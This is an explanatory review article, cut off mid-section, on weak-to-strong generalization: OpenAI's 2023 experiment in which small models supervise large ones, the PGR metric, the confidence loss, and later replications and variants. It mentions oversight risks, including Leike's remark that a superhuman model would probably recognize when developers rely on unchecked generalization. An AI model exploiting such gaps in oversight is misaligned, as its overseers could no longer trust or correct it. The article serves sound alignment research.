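# Weak-to-strong generalization after OpenAI's 2023 paper: how the experiment was adopted, varied and criticized, 2024 to 2026

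## The original experiment: a small model supervises a large one

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), which trained large language models on the answers of small ones and measured how much of the large models' ability this brought out. All twelve authors worked at OpenAI, and the effect interested them mainly as evidence about how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

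The paper gave later researchers an experimental design that anyone with two language models and a labeled dataset can rerun. It also reported measurements on OpenAI's own models as they stood in 2023.

### The problem behind the experiment

Developers shape the behavior of chat assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more common. The goal is alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers and users intend. RLHF can achieve this only to the extent that the raters can judge the outputs.

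*Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk by Burns and Izmailov at the OpenAI Forum (2024), compares rating a short program with rating a very long one. If a model writes a few lines of code with a note that the code multiplies numbers by two, a rater who reads code can easily check the note and mark the output down if it is wrong. If the model instead writes a million lines of very complicated code, human raters could no longer reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether the model's answers about it are honest, or whether the code is safe to run. They would still have to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and the model would be trained on those ratings.

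Burns saw a mild form of this already in early 2024, when OpenAI needed people who understood programming to evaluate its coding models. The worry has outlived the models of that time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, still set apart a class of hard-to-supervise tasks, on which flawed human judgment lets errors pass undetected. (Kirchner was also one of the twelve authors of 2023.)

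The problem is hard to study because it concerns future models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a talk that previewed the paper a few days before its release, Burns divided earlier alignment research into two groups. Theorists could address superhuman models but had no experiments to correct their ideas. Experimenters got that feedback from current models, whose outputs people could mostly still judge. OpenAI had formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 specifically to work on superhuman models, and the team wanted experiments that were relevant to them.

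The experiment uses a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's announcement of the paper, states the question as whether small models can supervise large models. Testing this doesn't require a superhuman system. Because the experimenters choose tasks whose answers they know, they can grade the large model's work even though the small model could not.

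The result was hard to predict. Training rewards the large model for matching the small model's labels, mistakes included. Izmailov pointed out in the forum talk that with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the large model should reproduce its supervisor. The reason to hope for better is pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A model that can write complicated code has plausibly also learned something about whether code does what a user asked for. If so, the labels only have to indicate which task the trainer wants, and quite bad labels might be good enough for that. Researchers call this eliciting a capability, as opposed to teaching one. Burns told the preview audience that he had conflicting intuitions about the outcome, and when he asked for predictions, someone guessed that the large model would get worse.

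### Three models and one score

The procedure needs a task with known correct answers (the ground truth), a small pretrained model and a large one. It has three steps.

1. *Create the weak supervisor.* The experimenters finetune the small model, which means training it further, on examples with correct labels. They then run it on examples outside its training set. Its predictions there, right or wrong, become the weak labels.
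2. *Train the strong student.* They finetune the large model on those same examples with the weak labels attached. The student never sees the correct answers.
3. *Train the strong ceiling.* They finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy serves as an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

The experimenters then test all three models on the same questions and score the answers against the ground truth. Burns and colleagues call step 2 "naive finetuning" when it uses the ordinary training loss with no additional technique.

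The split in step 1 keeps the supervisor from labeling its own training data. A model usually does better on examples it has trained on than on new ones, so those labels would overstate the supervisor's real ability. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues cut each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They also kept related examples, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half.

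To compare results across tasks the authors defined a score, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If a supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, its student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points. Its PGR is 0.5, which papers also write as 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that falls below its supervisor has a negative score. In a real case Izmailov described, a GPT-2-level supervisor got about 62% and GPT-4, trained on correct labels, got about 90%. A student with a PGR of 0.5 would get about 76% there.

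At the forum talk, a listener asked whether enough weakly labeled data could raise the score above 1. Izmailov replied that this can happen in practice through random noise, but that nobody should expect it, because the ceiling already represents the best the model can do on the task. He added the caveat that his team had not considered a setup where the ceiling model gets very little data and the student gets far more.

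PGR does not show the size of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. If the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60, 61 and 62%, PGR is 0.5, the same as for 60, 70 and 80%, though the first student has gained only one point. Computing PGR also requires ground truth, which would be missing if humans were supervising a superhuman model, so it is a laboratory measure. Burns and colleagues acknowledged a related hazard, that they had repeatedly checked their methods against the true answers. As a safeguard, they held back the largest model and about half of the language datasets during development.

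### The models and the tasks

The models came from the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. All were base models, without the later training that produces a chat assistant. In the paper, a "GPT-2-level" supervisor means a member of this family at about GPT-2's level. The experiment did not use the models that OpenAI had released as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

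Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on three kinds of task.

The first was a collection of 22 public language datasets, covering topics such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment. The researchers converted every dataset into yes/no questions. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into separate items, one for each candidate answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was right. They balanced the two classes so that random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The weak labels here were soft labels, meaning probabilities such as a 0.7 chance of "yes", so the student learned from the supervisor's confidence as well as its choice.

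The second task used chess puzzles from lichess.org. Each puzzle has one best move, which the model had to write out after reading the moves that led to the position. Here the student received only the supervisor's most likely move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student, and 5,000 more served as the test set. Unlike the other tasks, chess requires the model to produce an answer instead of choosing between two.

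The third task, reward modeling, is the closest to actual alignment work. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same request and say which they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the assistant can learn the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI's reward models give each response a score, and the difference between two scores is converted into the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other. The experiment used the company's own comparison data from ChatGPT. It measured only how often the reward model agreed with the human choice and left out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow. "Ground truth" on this task therefore means what a human rater preferred, which is less objective than the best move in a chess position.

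Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the experiment because the preference data is proprietary. OpenAI also replaced the names of the language datasets in its plots with shuffled numbers, for confidentiality, so readers can see that the method failed on some dataset but not which one.

### What naive finetuning recovered

In almost every combination of supervisor, student and task, the student beat its supervisor. How far it did so depended heavily on the task.

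The language datasets gave the best results. Even with very weak supervisors and students trained with many orders of magnitude more compute, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap, and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and with the size of the student. The second trend is encouraging because it means more capable students recovered more of the gap from the same poor labels. The paper's headline result for naive finetuning is that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. That figure is generous, since the median across the datasets was about 25% with the very smallest supervisor and the largest student.

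On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. But for any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Under the smallest supervisors, larger students were roughly as accurate as smaller ones while the ceiling rose, so the recovered share shrank. If small supervisors are a good stand-in for humans, this trend is worrying, because the gap between humans and the systems they supervise will presumably widen.

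GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games by players with Elo ratings of 1800 or higher, so the base models could solve some chess puzzles without finetuning. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues found that finetuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor sometimes made a student less accurate than it had been before. PGR can still be positive in such cases because it measures the student's gain over the supervisor's accuracy rather than over its own accuracy before finetuning.

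A listener at the preview talk had raised much the same objection, asking whether the large model would do better if the weak supervision were ignored. Burns answered that asking the model directly, without finetuning, was competitive for the very largest models, but that finetuning on weak labels did significantly better for smaller ones. That answer is reasonable for the language tasks, but the chess results in the appendix partly support the listener's objection.

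Results were worst in reward modeling, where the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. The paper's plotted accuracies for this task, including the ceilings, lie between roughly 60 and 72%, so a tenth of the gap is about one percentage point at most.

These results date from 2023 and come from models that nobody outside OpenAI could train. The basic effect on language tasks also appears in other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later found consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets with a small Qwen model and a larger Llama model. The original scores are not a limit either. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents doing the research had reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset with two small Qwen models, where two human researchers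 had reached 0.23. However, models, tasks and ceilings differ between studies, so a PGR of 0.97 in one is not directly comparable to 0.5 in another.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

On chess, student models did well under supervisors nearly their own size and badly under tiny ones, so an obvious remedy is to move up in smaller steps. Alignment researchers had for years discussed an idea called bootstrapping, in which people align a model only slightly smarter than themselves, use it to align a slightly smarter one, and so on. The idea was untested, but Burns and colleagues had models in a range of sizes and could try it.

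The researchers arranged models in increasing order of size. Only the smallest was trained on correct labels. It then labeled puzzles to train the second model, which labeled new puzzles to train the third, and so on. Each chain had two intermediate models between the original supervisor and the final student, and each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

On chess, bootstrapping raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) compared with training the strong student directly on the weak model's labels, most of all for larger students. The accuracy of bootstrapped students kept rising with size, whereas that of naively trained students flattened out as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

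In preliminary experiments, breaking the gap between the weak and strong models into smaller steps brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. The researchers conjectured that small steps help only where large steps work unusually badly. On chess, PGR dropped as the gap grew, so breaking it up helped. On the other two tasks, PGR held steady or rose with the gap, which left less to gain. The explanation fits all three cases, but the researchers devised it to fit them and did not test it on a fourth.

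Another reason for caution about long chains is that bootstrapping might lead to "model collapse," the deterioration that can occur when models train on other models' output over several generations. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) raised this question in the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but three steps of chess puzzles cannot settle it. A chain from human-level to vastly superhuman systems might need many more steps, and its builders would have no answer key for checking whether something had gone wrong along the way.

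### Generative finetuning for reward modeling

For reward modeling, the researchers tried a different remedy, based on a guess about why the task was hard. A base model has learned to continue text, and it may not prominently represent which of two replies a person would prefer. If so, a few noisy labels may not be enough to elicit that judgment. The researchers call this prominence salience, and more salient capabilities should be easier to elicit.

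Finetuning a model on relevant, unlabeled text can make a task more salient to it. Before the weak-label training, Burns and colleagues finetuned the student on the ChatGPT conversations with the same next-word objective as in pretraining. They discarded the human preferences and kept all the replies, including those that raters had ranked worst. The student could therefore learn what such conversations are like without, in principle, learning which replies people had preferred.

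The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned from the text what its weak supervisor could not have taught it. Collecting replies only from weaker models would have ruled this out, but they left that to future work.

The extra step improved the accuracy of both the student and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct preference labels. OpenAI therefore measured PGR against the higher ceiling, and the student still recovered roughly another 10 to 20% of the gap. PGR also rose in a variant where the weak supervisors received the extra step.

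Stopping training at the best moment adds to the gain from generative finetuning, but a real supervisor could not time it this way. On reward modeling with large gaps between supervisor and student, accuracy against the true labels often rose early in training, then dropped before the student had gone through the data once, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point raised PGR by around 5 percentage points, but finding that point requires the true labels, and the authors call it "cheating." Generative finetuning and perfectly timed stopping together brought PGR on reward modeling to 30 to 40%, close to the results on the other two tasks. Since only generative finetuning is a usable method, this figure is best read as a sign that the student had the information to be elicited.

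### How much the authors claimed

A third method, an added training term called the auxiliary confidence loss, brought the largest improvement in the paper, raising the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks to nearly 80%. It did not help on reward modeling. The confidence loss worked best for language, bootstrapping for chess, and generative finetuning for reward modeling. Burns and colleagues said that none of their methods worked in every setting and offered them as proofs of concept, not as techniques to deploy. I would give that caveat more weight, because choosing the best method for each task required the correct answers, which a person supervising a more capable model would not have.

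OpenAI's announcement was bolder in places. It opened by saying that a GPT-2-level model could elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities, to a level close to GPT-3.5. That holds for the language datasets with the confidence loss, but further down the page OpenAI conceded that the method still did not work on ChatGPT preference data. This limitation matters because developers use reward models, which are trained on such data, to align assistants. In the preview talk, Burns had already called good weak-to-strong generalization on key alignment tasks a totally open problem.

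The 2023 preprint also listed among its main findings evidence that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without additional work. The 2024 conference version changed "will likely" to "may." The weaker wording suits the evidence better, because the experiments show that a large model naively trained on a much smaller model's judgments leaves most of its ability on preference data unused. Applying that result to human raters and superhuman systems depends on the analogy between small models and people, and the paper listed ways in which that analogy could fail.

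The team also could not explain why naive finetuning did so much better on language datasets than on reward modeling. The preprint ends by listing this among its open questions, and in the forum talk two months later Burns said that the team had some ideas but did not really understand it. OpenAI published the code alongside the paper and announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, saying it especially welcomed work on weak-to-strong generalization. The easiest part of the experiment to change was the student's loss function.

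## The auxiliary confidence loss and other changes to the student's training

A loss function is the quantity that training reduces. In naive finetuning, it measures how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels, including the incorrect ones. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy drop late in training as students began to fit those errors, and the drop was larger on the language tasks than on reward modeling. On the language tasks, the typical student had recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap at its best point in training than at the end.

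A supervisor without the correct answers could stop training when the student best matches the weak labels on held-out examples, but the student then scored about 10 points lower than at its best point in training. The student therefore lost much of what it could do earlier in training.

A more direct test is to count how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions, a student that was always right would agree with it 70% of the time, so a student that agrees more often must share some of its mistakes. On all three kinds of task, naively trained students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy.

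Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. In a side experiment, they built supervisors whose errors the students could reproduce exactly, and the students barely outperformed those supervisors. When they replaced those errors with random ones at the same overall accuracy, the students did far better than their labels. A student's gains thus depend on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes as well as the number.

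### How the confidence loss works

The auxiliary confidence loss gives the student's own opinion a share in the label it trains on:

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" for question x, w(x) is the weak label, and h(x) is the student's own prediction "hardened" to 1 or 0. The weight on h(x) is α. CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which is lowest when the student's probability equals the target. Setting α to 0 gives naive finetuning.

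If the weak label for a question is 0.4, a low-confidence "no", and the student predicts 0.8, the student's prediction hardens to 1. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The confidence loss would therefore move the student only slightly, from 0.8 toward 0.7, while naive training would pull it toward 0.4 and so reverse its answer.

Two details in the paper's appendix make the confidence loss less likely to fail. The first is the threshold for hardening the student's predictions. The researchers set it so that exactly half the examples in each training batch count as "yes", rather than fixing it at 0.5. Without such a rule, a student could drift toward answering "yes" to everything, and the loss would then reinforce those answers. The rule assumes balanced classes, which OpenAI's datasets had, and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. It made little difference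 in most cases but a large difference in a few.

The second detail is a warm-up, in which the weight α rises steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This is probably because a student has to learn what the task is from the weak labels before its own answers are worth reinforcing.

The loss can also entrench a mistake. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.1, while the student assigns it 0.8. Naive training would correct the student. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.55, which is still a "yes". With α at 0.75, it is 0.775, almost the same as the student's own 0.8. Once α reaches 0.5, even a fully confident weak label cannot move the target past the midpoint to the other answer. The student can still be corrected if its probability falls below that of half the batch, because the batch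 threshold then flips its hardened prediction to 0 and the extra term starts pushing it toward "no".

The formula treats the student's disagreements with its supervisor the same way whether the student is right or wrong. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right when they disagree, so the student is more accurate than its supervisor only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. The loss relies on the student reaching that point fairly early in training, which is more plausible for a large student with a poor supervisor than for two models of similar ability.

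### What it recovered at OpenAI

The results followed that pattern. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% under naive finetuning to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. But smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little, or lowered performance, on some datasets where supervisor and student were close in size, or where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

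Burns and colleagues held GPT-4 back during development, so they did not get this result by tuning the method to it. But they also gave the largest students the heavier confidence-loss weight of 0.75, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of size.

The agreement measurements support the intended explanation, since the loss lowered agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In the few most successful cases, students matched the correct answers more often than the labels they had trained on. The loss also reduced the benefit of stopping training at the perfect time. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, perfect timing added about 15 points over ordinary stopping under naive training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

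This protection mostly disappeared when copying became trivial. In one variant, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, so the student could reproduce the weak label by reading it. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The loss still helped in several tasks, but it can't be relied on when the supervisor's errors are very easy to imitate.

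Most of the other changes the team tried did not work. Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank finetuning, which all limit how freely a model can fit its training data, brought no significant improvement. Neither did an existing loss designed to tolerate noisy labels. A simpler penalty that pushed the student's probabilities away from 0.5 helped in preliminary tests but generally did worse than the main loss in full finetuning. So the main loss's gain did not come from regularization in general, or from confidence alone. The researchers warn that they did not tune every alternative carefully.

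### A replication with open models

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, with most of the datasets taken from OpenAI's list. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where a gain was possible. On four others, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover.

EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, with α at 0.5, and compared it with plain cross-entropy. It scored models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. Models trained with the confidence loss scored higher on 16 of the 21 datasets, but one-sided tests gave p-values of .135 for the average difference and .079 for a rank-based comparison, both above the usual .05 threshold.

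Counting wins alone makes the result look stronger, because chance would produce a record at least as lopsided as 16 wins out of 21 only about 1% of the time. The other tests also account for the size of the differences, and their weaker results mean that the five losses tended to be larger than the wins. A method that usually helps a little and sometimes hurts a lot isn't an obvious default for a researcher choosing a loss function for a new dataset.

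The result is only weak evidence about the 80% figure, though. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's plot, assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On those assumptions, the student had about 256 times its supervisor's compute, whereas OpenAI's widest pair differed by a factor of ten million. OpenAI's curves show hardly any benefit from the loss at EleutherAI's position, so a large effect there would have contradicted the original paper almost as much as a failure at GPT-4's scale.

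EleutherAI's other interventions mostly failed:

- The team used the trained student to relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain.
- An entropy penalty, which replaces the hardened prediction with the student's actual probability, was not convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Nor was training only on examples about which the student was unsure.
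- The researchers also trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activations and used them to predict answers, drop the 10% most suspect weak labels or replace the labels altogether. These did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training on weak labels may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. Later results with larger students make it unlikely that this is true in general.

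### Adaptive weights and reversed losses

The fixed weight α gives the student's predictions the same influence on every question, even though they deserve more trust on some than on others. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed weight with one that varies from image to image, so that the student would rely on its own prediction when it is confident and on the supervisor otherwise.

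The formula as printed instead gives the student's prediction the least weight when the student disagrees most confidently with the supervisor. Let p be the probability the student gives its own top answer, and q the probability it gives the supervisor's top answer. The weight on the student's prediction simplifies to q / (p + q). When the two models agree, p equals q and the weight is one half. When they disagree, the weight is smaller, and it shrinks as the student grows more confident. In the running example, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so the student's prediction gets a weight of 0.2 and the target is 0.52. If p were 0.95 and q were 0.05, the weight would drop to 0.05 and the target to 0.43, which favors the supervisor's answer.

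The adaptive version nevertheless did slightly better than the original loss in the paper's experiments. When Guo and colleagues trained students on the supervisor's labels alone, it scored 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They did not report PGR, but their accuracies allow a rough calculation for one pair, in which a small MobileNet-V2 supervised a larger ResNet50. Standard distillation recovered about 48% of the gap, the original confidence loss 56% and the adaptive version 58%. Most of the benefit came from including the student's predictions at all, and little from the new weight. Many of the paper's other tables cover a different problem, in which students also trained on correct labels.

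Reversed losses change how the student's predictions are compared with the supervisor's, without adding the student's own prediction to the target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. Ordinary training uses the forward version, which heavily penalizes a student for giving almost no probability to an answer that has some probability under the supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that this suits a good teacher but not a weak one. A strong image classifier shown a cat may give "tiger" more probability than "dog", which is useful information about how animals resemble one another, but a weak classifier's minor probabilities may be noise. Reverse KL puts less pressure on the student to match them and lets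 it concentrate on the supervisor's main answer.

This argument applies most naturally when there are many possible answers, but the experiments had two. With two answers, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student matches the weak label exactly, so they differ only in how strong the gradient is before the student gets there. Reverse cross-entropy, a closely related loss, is instead lowest when the student is completely certain of whichever answer the supervisor prefers, but its gradient is weak when the supervisor is unsure.

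In the running example, where the student outputs 0.8 and the weak label is 0.4, naive training pushes the student's raw score down with a strength of 0.4, the gap between the two. The push is about 0.29 under reverse KL, about 0.06 under reverse cross-entropy, and 0.1 under the confidence loss. All three losses weaken the pull of an uncertain weak label, but only the confidence loss can reward the student for keeping an answer that contradicts the label.

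Yao and colleagues tested the idea on two public sets of human or AI preferences, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. With models from the GPT-2 series, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 comparisons, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Adding OpenAI's confidence term modestly improved results further on the harmlessness data. The models were small, with GPT-2-XL the largest, and each student trained on only 4,000 examples. The team warns that focusing on a supervisor's preferred answers could amplify its errors when the labels are very noisy.

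### Tests on larger students

Two later studies compared these losses on students of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-4 but larger than EleutherAI's. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained Qwen-14B under two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. They used OpenAI's published code and three of its language datasets, SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a story).

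Their comparison included two losses not yet described. The product loss multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities to form the target, which gives about 0.73 in the running example. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL. The table shows PGR in percent, with Lang and colleagues' own method in the last row.

| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 supervisor | BoolQ, GPT-2 supervisor | CosmosQA, GPT-2 supervisor | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B supervisor | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B supervisor | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B supervisor |
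|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product loss | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 53 | 4 | 21 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| Selective labels | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

The confidence loss beat naive finetuning in four of the six cases. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it left the student less accurate than the supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). This would be expected if the student's early answers were often wrong and the loss reinforced them, but the study did not test this explanation. The adaptive loss beat naive finetuning in only two cases, and its small advantage on images did not carry over to language.

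Reverse KL improved on naive finetuning in all six cases, sometimes by only two points. Of the methods that change only the loss, it looks like the safest in these results. The confidence loss gains more on SciQ but is riskier on BoolQ. The paper gives no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

The other study suggests that a reversed loss can't be relied on to improve results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used preference data, the kind of task on which OpenAI's confidence loss had not helped. It compared losses across 12 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student, with models from GPT-2 to Qwen-14B. The confidence loss and reverse cross-entropy each beat ordinary cross-entropy in only 7 of the 12.

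Whether the losses helped depended almost entirely on the dataset. On the helpfulness data, where accuracies were between 66 and 70%, both losses beat plain training in all six comparisons. On the harmlessness data, where plain training reached 93 to 96%, each beat it in only one. Discounting the supervisor could help little there because there was less disagreement and there were fewer errors. Reverse cross-entropy lowered the accuracy of the three Qwen pairs on this dataset by between half a point and just over a point, which suggests that the advantage seen with the smaller GPT-2 models may not carry over to larger ones.

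Xu and colleagues got steadier results with a confidence-adaptive loss, which uses reverse cross-entropy when the supervisor is unsure and ordinary cross-entropy when it is confident. This loss beat ordinary cross-entropy alone in all 12 comparisons, though often by a few tenths of a point or less. They also found that OpenAI's loss needs careful tuning of its warm-up, which is a drawback when there are no correct answers to tune against.

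### Deciding which labels to use

All these losses apply one rule to every example, whereas Lang and colleagues' selective method chooses each example's label according to whether the student is likely to be right. They train Qwen-14B to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer; if it is below, the student trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. This addresses the entrenchment problem directly, and the method had the highest PGR in every column of the table.

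The comparison is not quite fair to the other methods, because the researchers trained the estimate on correct answers from another dataset, the ARC science questions, which the competing losses did not have. In one check, they trained the student to make the same estimate but ignored it when choosing labels. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, this still raised PGR on SciQ from 45 to 64%, compared with 71% for the full method. On CosmosQA it raised PGR from 21 to 30%, compared with 45% for the full method, so using the estimate to select labels accounts for more of the gain there.

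The estimate also does not transfer reliably to every dataset. After training on ARC alone, it separated questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUC of 89% on SciQ, but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. The student might therefore lose this guidance on unfamiliar and difficult tasks, where it is most needed.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) leaves the loss unchanged and removes unreliable weak labels before training. Burns and colleagues had tried a simple version of this, keeping only the 5 to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. It helped when weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70 to 80%. *Trust Functions* instead trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether the supervisor's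 answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained this network on MMLU, a large public exam-style dataset with known answers, and then used it to score labels on five other datasets.

Students trained on the most trusted labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant for five of the eight students, which came from the OLMo 2 and Qwen3 model families, and for one other student the filtered weak labels were significantly better. The network was less reliable on a different kind of task, so it needs correct answers to questions of a similar form. The researchers did not compare it with the confidence loss.

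Uzunoğlu and colleagues' recovery scores can't be compared with OpenAI's 80% either, because they measure improvement from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. For their largest Qwen student, the supervisor scored 52.6%, the untrained student 79.4%, and the student trained on correct labels 87.0%. By OpenAI's formula, the untrained student would have a PGR of 78%, and naive finetuning on weak labels would raise it to 97%, so a high PGR on this task mostly reflects what the student could do before training. By their stricter measure, naive finetuning scores 87% and training on the filtered labels scores 101%.

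### Has anyone reproduced the 80%?

No one outside OpenAI is known to have reproduced the 80% figure. The closest comparisons are on the three language datasets with the 14-billion-parameter student, where the confidence loss raised the median PGR from 21% to 27% with GPT-2 as supervisor and from 21% to 33% with Qwen-1.8B. The original result came from a much larger student and 22 datasets, so these numbers don't refute it, but they suggest that researchers with a student of this size are unlikely to get close to 80%.

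The loss is difficult to test partly because it requires control over the training procedure, which companies' finetuning services don't normally give. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes a workaround for GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model whose weights outsiders cannot use. The student was trained on each question twice, once with the weak supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. This improved accuracy but weakened the style that the training was meant to transfer. The workaround imitates the idea of the confidence loss but lacks its threshold, warm-up and continually updated predictions, so the result can't show whether the original gain holds.

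Researchers have adopted the loss anyway. A later experiment on debate used it as a baseline. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) followed EleutherAI's setup and used the loss as the standard training objective for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Its strong models had seven to nine billion parameters, about the size at which EleutherAI had found only weak evidence that the loss helps.

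## Improving the weak supervisor with debate and ensembles

Besides changing the loss to limit the damage from the supervisor's errors, researchers can try to give the student better labels.

### Two places to intervene

In a 2023 Alignment Forum post, Ansh Radhakrishnan described better supervision and better generalization as "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem." Scalable oversight strengthens the supervisor, ideally until it is more capable than the system it oversees. It often uses that system to help, for example by having it debate a copy of itself. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor weak and tries to get the student to learn the right thing from poor labels.

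Since the two approaches act at different points, a developer can use both. In one of Radhakrishnan's examples, a human rater asks a model to criticize two of its replies, then says which one they prefer and how confident they are. Developers train a reward model either on only the confident choices or on all the choices with an added loss that rewards confidence. The criticism improves the labels, and the selection or the loss limits the harm from the remaining errors.

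In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Jan Leike, a co-author of the original OpenAI paper, listed eight ways to combine the two. In the one that uses debate, people judge debates between AI systems, and the strongest available model learns from those judgments how to judge new debates. Leike wanted to align models with up to about 10,000 times (four factors of ten) the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model, a target he called a rough educated guess. He guessed that naive weak-to-strong training might cover one factor of ten. Another one or two might come from judging work being easier than producing it, which would leave one or two for scalable oversight.

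Leike was wary of relying on generalization alone. He wrote that developers would be taking a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can check, and that a superhuman model would probably recognize when they were doing so. He thought developers could still use the method for validation, by training a model with scalable oversight and then evaluating it with a separate reward model trained on weak human labels.

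Radhakrishnan wanted researchers to treat the two approaches as one field and test them against each other, but saw a practical obstacle. Experiments on generalization are most interesting when the supervisor is far weaker than the student, but a supervisor in a debate must at least be able to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisors fell far short of that. Combining the approaches would therefore require a more capable supervisor, which would narrow the gap between supervisor and student.

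### Training supervisors on debates

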